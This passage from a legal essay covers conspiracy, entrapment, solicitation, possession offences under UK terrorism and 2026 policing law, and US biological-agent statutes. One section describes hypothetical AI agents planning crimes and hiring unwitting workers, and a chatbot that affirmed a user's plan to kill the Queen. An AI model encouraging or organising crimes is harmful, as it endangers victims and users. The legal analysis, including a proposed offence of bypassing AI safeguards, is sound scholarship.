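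The foreseeability test also lets a jury convict a person of a crime that requires intent when he was, at most, careless about what his partner might do. In 2025 a prisoner, Deon Reese, asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Pinkerton*. His lawyers said that the jury had rejected the prosecution's claim that he shot a robbery victim, concluded that an alleged partner had done it, and still convicted him. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Brief Amicus Curiae* (2025) supported him. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that a person who joins in one crime, foreseeing that his partner may commit another, is guilty of the second only if he intended to assist or encourage it. His foresight is only evidence of that intention.

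### Plans the police have already defeated

In another American case, the police seized illegal drugs from a truck and set up a sting. The drivers took the truck to a meeting place and paged their contacts, and the police arrested Recio and another man who came to collect it. It was hard to show that the two had joined the conspiracy before the police stopped the truck. The federal appeal court for the western states had held that a conspiracy ends automatically once its object becomes impossible, which would mean that there was no conspiracy left for anyone to join after the seizure.

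The Supreme Court rejected this in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003). The crime is the agreement, and people who don't know that the police have the drugs can go on agreeing to distribute them. Courts use similar reasoning to convict someone who takes delivery of snuff believing it is heroin. The 1977 Act also covers agreements to commit an offence that turns out to be impossible.

The appeal court had feared that police might make an arrested smuggler ring everyone in the telephone directory and ask for help with a load they had already seized. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, answered that the example was troubling because it resembled entrapment, which the law forbids separately. Much of the protection against such tactics therefore depends on how well the entrapment defence works.

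### The danger of groups and the ease of the charge

The traditional justification for conspiracy law is that groups are more dangerous than individuals. The Supreme Court gave three reasons in 1915 and repeated them in *Pinkerton*: conspirators plot deliberately, they train one another for further crimes, and their secrecy makes them hard to catch.

*Conspiracy Theory* (2003), an article by the law professor Neal Katyal, gives a modern version of this argument, drawing on psychology and economics. People in groups tend to adopt more extreme positions than they would alone, and loyalty makes it harder to back out. A group can also divide the work among specialists. Katyal adds that conspiracy law makes gangs less efficient by giving leaders a reason to tell their members less. A minor member faces a heavy sentence for what the others do, so prosecutors can offer him a lighter one in exchange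 for his testimony.

There are reasons to doubt that groups are always worse. Each new member may lose his nerve, quarrel with the rest or go to the police. The psychological experiments mostly asked ordinary volunteers to discuss made-up choices, which is quite different from planning a robbery. The argument also applies better to a lasting gang than to two friends who form a plan in one evening. In 1925 the senior federal appeal judges complained that prosecutors were using conspiracy charges to turn joint minor offences into felonies and to bring in improper evidence. They wrote that the theory assumed a serious and continuing group scheme, which many prosecutions did not involve.

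Justice Robert Jackson made the best-known complaint about conspiracy in *Krulewitch v. United States* (1949), calling it an "elastic, sprawling and pervasive offense". In English law, people can still be guilty of conspiracy to defraud even if the fraud would be neither a crime nor a civil wrong if one person did it alone.

A conspiracy charge also makes proof easier. Normally one person's words are not evidence against another, but if there is other evidence that both belonged to the conspiracy, a court can use against one what the other said to further it. Rutledge worried about the psychological advantage this gives prosecutors, since jurors may come to see proof against one defendant as proof against all.

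Katyal's argument is a fair reason to make serious plots a crime, but it supports *Pinkerton* less well. A court can punish a man for plotting by convicting him of the plot, and the hope of getting him to testify is an uncomfortable reason to convict him of something he did not do.

### Asking for a crime and helping with one

If the friend refuses to take part, there is no agreement, but the office worker may already have committed a crime by asking. Americans call this crime solicitation. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is guilty if he commands, encourages or requests someone to commit a crime, with the purpose of bringing it about. He is guilty even if the other person says no or never receives the message.

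The old English equivalent, incitement, did not cover someone who helped without urging. A man who lent a burglar a ladder without encouraging him committed no offence if the burglar never attempted the burglary. On 1 October 2008, the Serious Crime Act 2007 replaced common-law incitement with three offences that also cover assistance. Prosecutors can charge them whether or not anyone commits or attempts the intended crime.

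Section 44 applies to someone who does something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and intends to encourage or assist it. Section 45 applies to someone who believes that the offence will be committed and that his act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 applies to someone who believes that one or more of several offences will be committed, such as a man who lends a van knowing that the borrower will use it for either a burglary or a robbery.

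A shopkeeper who sells the office worker rat poison seldom wants anyone to die, so sections 45 and 46 matter most to suppliers. If he finds the buyer odd and wonders what the poison is for, he isn't guilty. Crown Prosecution Service guidance says that belief means more than suspicion. Suspicion is not enough even if he deliberately shuts his eyes to the truth, although a jury may consider both in deciding what he believed. If the buyer has told him the poison is meant for a colleague and he believes it, he commits the offence by selling, even if the buyer later throws the poison away. Section 50 gives a defence to a person who acted reasonably in the circumstances he knew of or reasonably believed to exist.

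American courts have faced a similar question about when a seller becomes his customer's co-conspirator. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy merely because they may have known what the goods were for. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have used. Morphine, unlike sugar, was already restricted by law, and the quantities alone suggested illegal use. Congress has since gone further for terrorism by creating separate offences of providing material support.

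### Agreeing with an informant

Suppose the friend goes to the police, who send him back with a microphone to say yes. The office worker believes he has an accomplice, but the friend does not intend to commit murder.

Under a *bilateral* rule, a conspiracy requires at least two people who really intend the crime. The American federal courts follow this rule, and Australia's federal statute, as set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *11.5 Conspiracy*, requires that the accused "and at least one other party" intended an offence. Under a *unilateral* rule, which the Model Penal Code and many states adopted, the court asks only whether the accused himself agreed. Supporters of the unilateral rule say that the accused is just as dangerous whether or not the other person meant it. Opponents reply that the offence exists because groups are dangerous, that no group has formed in these cases,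 and that a solicitation charge already covers him.

English law is less clear on whether both parties must intend the crime. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, they must. In *R v Anderson* (1985), though, the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had agreed to supply wire for a prison escape but claimed he never meant the plan to succeed, and later courts have had to explain the decision away.

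In *Yip Chiu-Cheung v The Queen* (1994), an appeal from Hong Kong, the only proven co-conspirator was an undercover officer. The judges upheld the conviction because the officer intended to carry heroin out of Hong Kong, even though his motive was to catch the dealers. But an agreement with only an informant who means to have everyone arrested before the crime can happen is probably not a conspiracy.

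| Law | Is an agreement with only an informant enough? | Overt act? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1977 Act | Probably not, unless the informant means the crime to go ahead | No | As for the intended crime; for murder, life is possible but not mandatory |
| US federal law, section 371 | No | Yes | Five years for a felony |
| US federal drug and money-laundering statutes | No | No | As for the intended crime |
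| Model Penal Code | Yes | Yes, except for the two gravest classes of felony | As for the intended crime, but one level lower for the gravest class |
| Australian federal law | No | Yes | As for the intended crime |

### The bridge plot and the entrapment defence

In October 2011 a paid FBI informant with a criminal record met Douglas Wright at an Occupy Cleveland protest in Ohio. Over the next six months the informant recorded Wright and four other men, including Brandon Baxter, as they discussed what to attack. The men first considered toppling bank signs under cover of smoke grenades, then settled on the bridge that carries Route 82 over the Cuyahoga Valley. An undercover FBI agent sold them what they believed was plastic explosive for $450. On 30 April 2012 they placed the devices at the bridge, drove off and sent the code to set them off. The explosive was inert, and the police arrested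 all five.

Four pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the fifth, Joshua Stafford, in 2013. Their sentences ranged from six to eleven and a half years. News 5 Cleveland reported in October 2026 that Baxter had left prison in 2020 and now faced federal charges over the toxin ricin.

The conspiracy charge was straightforward. Five men had agreed with one another, which satisfied the bilateral rule without counting the informant, and paying for the explosive was an overt act. They were also guilty of an attempt, since they had done everything they thought necessary to blow up the bridge. The main dispute was over the informant's role. Defence lawyers and sympathetic journalists said he gave the men casual work and beer and kept the plan moving when it drifted. Steven Dettelbach, the chief federal prosecutor for northern Ohio, said the charges were based on the men's plans and actions, not their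 words or beliefs.

In American federal courts, a person has a defence of entrapment if government agents induced him to commit a crime that he was not already predisposed to commit. Merely offering an opportunity is not inducement. Once the defendant properly raises the issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was predisposed before the government first approached him, under *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Jacobson was a Nebraska farmer who ordered illegal pornography after 26 months of mailings from organisations that the government had invented, and the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Courts in some states, such as California, ask instead whether the police behaved in a way likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the crime. English law has no entrapment defence, but under *R v Looseley* (2001) a judge should stop the prosecution if the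 police did more than provide an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime.

Unlike an early arrest, a sting can show whether suspects would go through with a plan. The Ohio men went as far as sending the code. But the recordings can't show whether they would ever have found explosives, or stayed interested, without a helpful older man and a willing seller. The entrapment test depends on their state of mind before they met him, and there is always less evidence of that than of what they did afterwards.

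For *Illusion of Justice* (2014), the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute examined 27 federal terrorism cases from investigation to imprisonment. They interviewed 215 people, including defendants, relatives, lawyers, judges and prosecutors. Drawing on earlier studies, they reported that informants had figured in nearly half of more than 500 federal terrorism convictions since 2001, and that in almost 30 per cent of those cases the informant had played an active part in the plot.

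They argued that agents had sometimes picked out American Muslims for their religious or political views, and had targeted people with mental disabilities or little money. In one example, an informant tempted the leader of a group of four men from Newburgh, New York, with an offer of up to $250,000. The judge who sentenced the men said the government had come up with the crime, provided the means and removed the obstacles.

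The Justice Department had already answered this kind of criticism in 2010, when Attorney General Eric Holder told a Muslim civil rights group that undercover operations were essential for preventing attacks and that people who described a recent sting in Oregon as entrapment did not have their facts straight. The government could also point out that, by the time of the report, no defendant in a federal terrorism trial after 2001 had won acquittal on an entrapment defence.

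Neither argument shows how many of these defendants were dangerous. The researchers chose cases that raised concerns, so their 27 can't show how common the abuses were. The government's record in court is weak evidence too. Most defendants plead guilty, often under the threat of decades in prison, and a jury that has watched a man try to set off a bomb is unlikely to think much about what he was like a year earlier.

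### When software does the recruiting

An informant is a person, so one can in principle make an agreement with them. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a partner that is not a person. It is an AI agent (software that pursues a goal with little supervision) that plans a crime and hires people through online labour platforms to do the physical parts. A site where AI agents can hire people already exists. In one listing, an agent sought somebody to hand its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club.

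If the user wants the crime committed, English law can hold him responsible. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she innocently passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife was not, because a person who uses an *innocent agent* to commit a crime commits it himself. The people the software hires are also innocent agents if they don't know what their work is for. Krook describes a terrorist attack split into five lawful errands, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sports event, where no worker could guess the purpose of his own errand. A worker who knows the purpose is guilty as a helper, even if a program hired him.

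Cases are harder when no person wants the crime. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to make him lots of money, and it sets up a pyramid scheme through hired workers. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the workers may have known nothing.

Krook sets out five scenarios, each with a user, a software agent, a developer and a hired worker. He finds one clear case of liability among the twenty entries, ten that depend on what the person knew or intended, and nine with no liability. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine entries without liability belong to the software agent, which is never liable. For a victim, it matters whether anybody is guilty, and in most of the scenarios that depends on what the user or the workers knew.

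Krook's account of the law needs correcting in two places. He writes, citing a 2006 Law Commission report, that helpers who gave no encouragement go free if the user abandons the crime, but Parliament closed that gap with the Serious Crime Act 2007. He also suggests that a user is liable for a bigger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible, but the UK Supreme Court in *Jogee* rejected the reasoning of the main case he cites. A user who foresees that his agent may go further than he asked is therefore safer from prosecution than Krook supposes.

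Krook discusses conspiracy only between human users, not whether the software itself could be party to an agreement. Under the 1977 Act it almost certainly could not, because a conspirator must agree with another "person". Companies count as persons, but in *R v McDonnell* (1966) an English judge held that a man could not conspire with a company of which he was the sole director, because only one human mind was involved. The exemption for agreements with young children also suggests that software could not be a party. Even the unilateral rule might not help a prosecutor, since the Model Penal Code too refers to agreeing with another person. Two people could still conspire through software if each knew of the common plan and the software only carried messages between them.

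Someone who plots only with an AI agent is therefore a lone planner in law, and does not commit conspiracy by typing out the plan. But the agent may provide much of what Katyal thinks makes groups dangerous, including specialist skills, division of labour and encouragement. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had told a chatbot companion that he meant to kill the Queen, and it had replied, "That's very wise."

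Krook thinks a human who spoke to Chail like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The 2007 Act fits better, because it applies even when nobody completes the crime. Neither route works against a chatbot. If a company's chatbot talks a user into a crime, the user has no entrapment defence in the United States either, because that defence covers only inducement by the state.

Krook rejects prosecuting the software, which could start again under a new account. He proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, and strict liability for developers whose systems cause large-scale harm. Strict liability for workers seems the least fair, as courts could convict the person who rented the storage unit. The safeguards offence looks more promising because it punishes something the user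 chose to do, though Krook concedes that it could catch researchers who test the systems. It would also protect the one advantage an AI system has over a corrupt friend as a lone planner's partner, that its makers can build it to refuse.

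## Offences of possession

A lone planner who tells no one doesn't commit conspiracy, and in England he may reach his victim's door before he is guilty of an attempt. Possession offences fill much of that gap. If the office worker has bought something the law restricts, or something it is a crime to possess with intent to kill, he is guilty while it is still in his kitchen cupboard.

### Why possession suits prevention

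To prove possession, a prosecutor generally has to show that the accused had control of the thing and knew he had it. The accused need not have known exactly what it was. A man who knows there are pills in his pocket possesses them even if he thinks they are aspirin, though his mistake may give him a defence.

Edwards (2018), in *Counter-terrorism and counter-law*, calls possession a "situational" offence because the law punishes a state of affairs rather than an action. If an officer testifies to finding the item on the accused, the defence can seldom credibly challenge this. The accused's reason for having the item often comes up only when he defends himself.

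Possession also gives the police more time to act. An attempt may last a few minutes, but a person can possess a gun for years, and the police can search his house on any day in that time without guessing when he will use it.

One objection to possession offences is that a crime is supposed to require conduct, but a person can possess something while asleep. The legal philosopher Andrew Simester replies that there must be some event the person could have controlled, such as acquiring the thing or failing to get rid of it. On this view, a traveller is not guilty merely because a stranger has just slipped drugs into her bag.

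Edwards reports that the Crown Prosecution Service listed 155 successful counter-terrorism prosecutions, involving 391 charges, between the passage of the Terrorism Act 2006 and the end of 2016. About two-thirds of the charges were for special terrorism offences, all of them inchoate, preparatory or situational. Many of the rest were ordinary conspiracy and possession charges.

Proof of possession is only as reliable as the search that produced it. *Practice and Procedure*, a case digest by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, describes a man who was sentenced to 14 years in 1996 for possessing a gun and ammunition without a certificate and heroin with intent to supply. An appeal court quashed his convictions after substantial doubt arose about the honesty of police officers who had helped gather the intelligence behind the search of his home. When an offence consists only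 of having something, a jury that wrongly trusts the police has little other evidence to consider.

### Four ways to design the offence

Under a *flat ban*, possessing an item is a crime whatever the person intends to do with it. English law bans certain weapons this way. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men had an electric stun gun that they said they thought was a torch. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because possessing a prohibited weapon is a strict liability offence.

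For *possession with intent*, the prosecutor must also prove what the accused meant to do, such as supply heroin or endanger life with a gun.

For *possession in suspicious circumstances*, the prosecutor must prove that the accused had the thing in a setting that calls for an explanation. It is then largely up to the accused to provide one. A common example is carrying a knife in a public place without good reason.

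Offences of *possession without a licence* punish people for avoiding a check. A farmer with a firearm certificate may keep a rifle, but his neighbour commits a crime by keeping the same rifle without one. Members of the public in Britain now also need a Home Office licence to acquire or keep some poisons. This goes further than the register Mill proposed, because an official can refuse a licence.

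| Design | What the prosecutor must prove | Example | The office worker's poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | He had it | Stun gun | Guilty if the substance is banned, even if he wanted it for rats |
| With intent | He had it and meant to do harm with it | Heroin with intent to supply | Guilty only if the jury is sure he meant to poison someone |
| Suspicious circumstances | He had it in a setting that calls for an explanation | Knife in a public place | Guilty if the setting looks sinister and he can't explain it |
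| Without a licence | He had it and lacked permission | Rifle without a certificate | Guilty if he has no licence; not guilty of this offence if he has one, even if he is planning a murder |

An offence that requires proof of intent to harm is the most accurate design, but the hardest to prove. A flat ban on possessing poison is easy to enforce, but it also covers a man who only wants to kill rats. A licensing scheme spares him if he fills in the form, but it doesn't stop a murderer whose application is approved.

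### Articles for terrorism

Section 57 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* is the best-known British offence of possession in suspicious circumstances. A person is guilty if he has an article, such as a bag of fertiliser, a map or a phone, in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that he has it for a purpose connected with terrorism. He has a defence if he proves that he had no such purpose. If the article was in a place he occupied or regularly used, the court may assume it was his unless he proves that he didn't know about it or had no control over it. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

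On its face, this means that a person can go to prison for failing to dispel a suspicion. The Court of Appeal narrowed the offence in *R v Zafar* (2008). The defendants, one of whom was a schoolboy when arrested, had extremist material on their computers. The prosecution said they meant to get training and then commit terrorist acts in Afghanistan. According to the New Law Journal, the defendants' main argument was that section 57 required a direct connection between the article and an intended act of terrorism. The court agreed and quashed the convictions. Propaganda that might have strengthened someone's resolve to travel was too far removed from any attack.

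### Information useful to a terrorist

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect or record information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to possess a document containing such information. When the Act first came into force, the maximum sentence was ten years.

In 2019 Parliament raised the maximum sentence to 15 years and made it an offence to view such a document online, even without saving it. An early version of the bill would have covered only people who viewed the material at least three times, but ministers dropped that condition. Someone who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions and saves the answer has probably made a record, so the offence doesn't depend on finding a ready-made manual.

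The accused has a defence if he had a "reasonable excuse". In 2019 Parliament added a non-exhaustive list of examples, including journalism, academic research, and neither knowing nor having reason to believe that the document contained such information.

In *R v AY* (2010), the Court of Appeal set out what the prosecution must prove under section 58. The document must be likely to be of practical use to a terrorist in particular, rather than of general use, so an ordinary street map would not count. The accused must have known that he had the document and what kind of information it contained. The prosecution need not prove that he wanted to hurt anyone. Section 58 is therefore closer to a flat ban than to section 57, although the accused can offer an excuse.

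### R v G and R v J

In *R v G; R v J* (2009), the House of Lords explained how the two sections differ. G was a young man serving three and a half years for offences unconnected with terrorism. He had a diagnosed mental illness, and he said he had collected terrorist material to "wind up" prison officers who were provoking him. J had a far larger collection. 5KBW, the barristers' chambers whose members prosecuted him, reports in *R v G, R v J* that it included several hundred hours of recordings and several thousand pages of documents, held on a laptop, an iPod, a phone and many discs.

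In an earlier case, *R v K*, the Court of Appeal had treated almost any explanation as a reasonable excuse, provided the purpose was not terrorism. On that reading, wanting to annoy a prison officer would be enough. The Lords thought this left the word "reasonable" without meaning and merely repeated the defence in section 57. Someone who wants the information for a bank robbery can explain why he has it, but his explanation is not a reasonable excuse. Neither G's wish to provoke the officers nor his illness was a reasonable excuse.

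Section 57 depends on the circumstances in which someone has an article, while section 58 depends on the nature of the information. To show how far section 58 reaches, Edwards imagines a burglar whom the police find with plans of the local police station. He can be guilty of a terrorism offence even if he intended only burglary.

The Lords refused to limit the defence to a few approved excuses, such as having found the document on a train and being on the way to hand it in. The jury decides whether an excuse is reasonable unless it is obviously good or obviously bad. In *AY*, a man of Somali origin had two manuals on explosives and terrorism, a video on making a suicide vest and another on making improvised bombs. He said that he had collected them so that Somalis could defend themselves against Ethiopian troops. The first jury couldn't agree. Before the retrial, prosecutors asked for a ruling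 that this could never be a reasonable excuse.

The Court of Appeal refused, because an excuse nearly always involves a purpose. A bomb disposal expert who keeps such a manual to train soldiers, for example, relies on that purpose as his excuse. But the court listed several ways the prosecution could answer AY. It could show that his story was false, or argue that one side's use of suicide vests in a civil war is hardly pure self-defence. It could also argue that even with an honest defensive aim, it was unreasonable to circulate such methods.

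The result is sensible for an expert, but someone who downloads a bomb manual out of morbid interest may not learn whether his reason was good enough until a jury has decided. Edwards objects that people cannot use such a law to guide their conduct. Tadros argues that much of what section 58 covers is so plainly not wrong that nobody should need an excuse for it.

Prosecutors can also use section 58 against someone they accept is not planning terrorism. Ryan McGee, a British soldier with openly racist views, built a working nail bomb. The Crown Prosecution Service did not charge him with preparing terrorism because it concluded that he never meant to use the bomb for violence. He received two years for the explosives and one year under section 58 for the information, served at the same time.

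### What a reverse burden does

A *reverse burden* is a rule that makes the accused prove or raise an innocent explanation. If he bears the *legal burden*, he must persuade the jury that his explanation is more likely true than not. If he bears only the *evidential burden*, he must produce enough evidence for the jury to consider it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

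Suppose a man has a knife in his bag, and the jurors think there is a 40 per cent chance that he was taking it to a friend's house to cook. If he bears the legal burden, they must convict him despite that doubt, but if he bears only the evidential burden, they must acquit him.

Sections 57 and 58 both use the word "prove", which would normally place the legal burden on the accused. But under section 118 of the same Act, if the accused raises enough evidence of a defence, it succeeds unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt. The same rule makes it easier to rebut the assumption in section 57 about articles found on someone's premises. English courts place a heavier burden on a person found with a knife in public, who must prove a good reason for having it. They have held that this is compatible with the presumption of innocence.

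The practical justification for reverse burdens is that the accused knows why he has the thing, while a prosecutor would otherwise have to rule out every innocent reason anyone might have. A chef carrying a knife can easily say that he was on his way to work. But not everyone can support a true story with evidence, and people often have things for no particular reason.

Even an evidential burden changes what the prosecution has to prove. Possessing fertiliser becomes wrong when it is meant for a bomb. Yet under section 57 the prosecution need only prove, to the criminal standard, that the circumstances look suspicious. If the accused says nothing, the jury may convict him without being sure that he had a terrorist purpose. This satisfies the narrow presumption of innocence, because the prosecution has proved every element of the offence as Parliament defined it. But it fits badly with the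 trust Duff described, because the accused has to reassure the state about his intentions.

Edwards can accept a partial reversal when the state of affairs is itself the evil, as with illegal weapons, but finds it more troubling when the conduct is harmless. His example is the English offence of going equipped for stealing. Walking down the road with a toolbox is lawful, but if an article was made or adapted for burglary, a court may treat possession alone as evidence of a criminal purpose.

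### Dubber on policing

The legal scholar Markus Dubber made the fullest case against possession offences as a tool of policing, in a 2001 article on American law. He argued that they had replaced vagrancy laws, which police used to remove people they thought undesirable until the courts struck many of those laws down as too vague. Possession offences are precise enough to satisfy a court, and there are so many that most people could break one without noticing. Dubber's examples ranged from guns, drugs and burglary tools to undersized catfish in Louisiana. He thought the real aim was to find and lock up people whom the authorities considered dangerous, and that possessing an object gave the authorities legal grounds to do so.

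Search powers make this easier. *Turning a spotlight on stop and search*, by StopWatch, describes British powers that require an officer to have reasonable suspicion and others that, in some circumstances, don't. An officer who doesn't need suspicion can choose whom to search, and if he finds a forbidden item, he has found a crime. People the police seldom search can carry the same item undetected for years.

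A defender of possession offences could reply that this is a complaint about searches. Parliament could restrict stop and search, or require better records of it, and still keep the ban on handguns. Dubber, moreover, was writing mainly about American drug and gun laws, under which the police make huge numbers of arrests, whereas sections 57 and 58 produce comparatively few cases. The reply is only partly convincing, because the police can't enforce a possession offence without searching people. The design of the offence also affects how tempting it is to search. An officer who finds a kitchen knife has a case straight away if carrying it is the crime, but must still find out what the person meant to do if the crime requires intent.

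Edwards quotes Dubber's later, broader verdict that policing is unconstrained "by principles of any kind". This seems too strong for England, where judges have narrowed section 57 and Parliament has lightened the burden of proof that the section places on defendants. But both changes help a person only after the police have arrested him.

### Ashworth on unfairness

Ashworth's objection would apply even if the police searched everyone equally. In a 2011 article he argued that many possession offences are unfair because they punish someone for a risk without showing that he had decided to do harm, or even that harm was likely. The owner would have to make a further choice before anyone got hurt, and a responsible person might never make it. He suggested that legislatures should not create a possession offence unless the prosecution must show a "probable danger" that someone will do serious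 harm with the object.

The test would affect the four designs differently. Possession with intent would usually pass. Section 57, even after *Zafar*, would need redrafting so that the prosecution had to prove the danger from the start. Section 58 would cover far fewer people. A flat ban on handguns could hardly survive in its present form, because most people who want to keep a pistol would never shoot anyone, and prosecutors could rarely show that a particular pistol would probably be used to kill.

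That last consequence is the best reason to doubt the test. A legislature can ban handguns without thinking that every owner is dangerous. It may think that nobody can tell in advance which owners are, that some guns will be stolen, and that people lose little by giving them up. An owner who keeps his gun is then at fault for breaking a reasonable common rule, whatever his intentions. The argument works well for pistols but badly for information, because historians, novelists and worried citizens have reasons to read about terrorism. It also doesn't justify convicting people who didn't know they had the forbidden thing, like the two men with the "torch". Ashworth's complaint is hardest to answer in their case, because they broke the rule without choosing to.

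Requiring a licence avoids some of the unfairness. The unlicensed owner has ignored a rule he could easily have followed, so his guilt doesn't depend on a guess about what he would have done next. But this holds only if ordinary people can learn that they need a licence and have a fair chance of getting one.

### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, contains two new possession offences with opposite designs. In July the law firm DWF told police forces, in *Crime and Policing Act*, that the Act was coming into force in stages. Late that month the official text still marked both offences as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

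Section 28 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a weapons offence to the Criminal Justice Act 1988. A person commits it if he has a "relevant weapon" and intends to use it for unlawful violence, to make someone believe that violence will follow, or to cause serious unlawful damage to property. He also commits it if he has the weapon and intends to enable another person to do any of these things. Relevant weapons include offensive weapons and the bladed or pointed articles that people may not carry in public without good reason. The maximum sentence is seven years, up from the four the government first proposed.

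This is possession with intent. The accused does not have to prove anything, and the offence applies at home as well as in the street. It would have been closer to an adequate charge against Geddes, the man in the school lavatories, if prosecutors could have shown that he meant to threaten a child with his knife.

Nearly every household has a kitchen knife, though, so having one often won't distinguish the accused from anyone else. The case will then depend on evidence of what he was thinking, such as a diary or a message to a friend. Unlike the Model Penal Code's test for attempts, section 28 doesn't require the conduct to corroborate the purpose, so a man who writes furious messages he doesn't mean could be in serious trouble if the police take them literally.

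Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence concerning "child sexual abuse image-generators" to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A person commits it by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence covers AI models. The maximum sentence is five years.

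This is a flat ban with defences. The prosecution need not show that the accused ever produced an image or planned to. He has a defence if he can "prove" that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was, or that someone sent it to him unasked and he didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover people working to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom. The section has no equivalent of section 118 of the Terrorism Act, so on its ordinary meaning the accused bears the legal burden. A court might still lighten that burden. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, most of the Law Lords were prepared to read "prove" as meaning only that the accused must raise the issue, to protect the presumption of innocence.

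According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers wanted the ban because the models were legal even though the images they produced were already illegal. Offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse material or on the likeness of a particular child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, had found a web page linking to models built around 128 named victims.

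Much of the usual argument against flat bans is weak here. A model adapted for this purpose has no innocent use, so the ban should produce few false positives, and Ashworth's "probable danger" would often be easy to show. Training a model on photographs of a real victim also wrongs that child before anyone runs the model.

The factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, but the Act contains no exemption for them. They must rely on the words "made or adapted", which should exclude a general image model that somebody else misuses. Parliament chose a narrower offence for "nudification tools", which produce fake intimate images of real people. It banned making, adapting and supplying these tools, but not possessing them.

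Parliament also extended the ban on written guidance for abusers to cover AI-generated images. Section 76 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence in Scotland of possessing advice about abusing children or creating such images. Like section 58 of the Terrorism Act, it applies to information rather than tools.

A flat ban can obstruct people who work on prevention. Checking whether a model can produce abuse images, for example, may require possessing what the law forbids. The Act therefore lets a minister permit approved organisations to hold image generators for purposes such as testing. This arrangement is close to a licensing system, an approach governments have taken furthest with dangerous pathogens and toxins.

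## Laws on biological agents

American law on dangerous pathogens and toxins combines nearly all the kinds of possession offence. A person who has such a substance may be guilty because he means to hurt someone with it, because no peaceful purpose could explain it, because he never registered, or because he has a criminal record. The office worker who makes a toxin at the fifth stage of his plan already risks a life sentence, though an English court would not yet convict him of attempted murder.

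### The treaty duty

These laws grew out of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep agents and toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) The drafters defined the ban by purpose instead of listing organisms, so it also covers pathogens that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972.

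Article IV requires each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the same conduct on its territory. This duty leads to criminal offences for private people. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004), a briefing for the US Congress, mistakenly attributes it to Article VII, which deals with help for a country endangered by a breach of the treaty. The mistake may come from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, where the matching duty is in Article VII. In 2004 the UN Security Council went further in Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws against private people making or acquiring such weapons, and to keep the materials secure.

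The US Senate approved the Convention in 1974, but Congress did not pass a criminal statute to implement it until 1990. A note in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* records Congress's assurance that "Nothing in this Act is intended to restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research". The first version covered only weapons, and Congress added attempts, threats and conspiracies in 1996. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, it created two offences that don't require proof of a plan to hurt anyone, and in 2002 it added penalties for failing to register.

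### The American offences

The table lists the main current offences in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A *select agent* is a pathogen or toxin on a federal list of those that may be held only with registration. A *restricted person* is someone the law bars from holding select agents because of their status, such as a past conviction.

| Section | Conduct | Mental element | Main exceptions | Maximum sentence |
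|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Making, acquiring, transferring or possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon; helping a foreign state or an organisation to do so; attempting, threatening or conspiring to do so | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | Disease prevention, protection, bona fide research, other peaceful purposes | Life |
| 175(b) | Possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowledge; no hostile purpose required | Reasonable peaceful justification; agents still in their natural surroundings | 10 years |
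| 175b(a) | Possessing, shipping or receiving a select agent as a restricted person | Knowledge | Agents in their natural surroundings; whatever the regulations exclude or exempt; authorised government work | 10 years |
| 175b(b) | Transferring a select agent to an unregistered person | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient is unregistered | Agents in their natural surroundings; whatever the regulations exclude or exempt | 5 years |
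| 175b(c) | Possessing a select agent without the required registration | Knowledge of possession | Agents in their natural surroundings; whatever the regulations exclude or exempt | 5 years |
| 175c | Producing, acquiring, possessing or using the smallpox virus | Knowledge | Work under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services | Life, with a minimum of 25 years |

Sections 175(a) and 175(b) are not limited to a list of agents. According to the Congressional Research Service, the statutory definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism that can cause disease in a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, so bread mould would qualify. The definition can be this wide because other parts of the offences, such as the requirement that the agent be kept for use as a weapon, exclude cases like ordinary mouldy bread.

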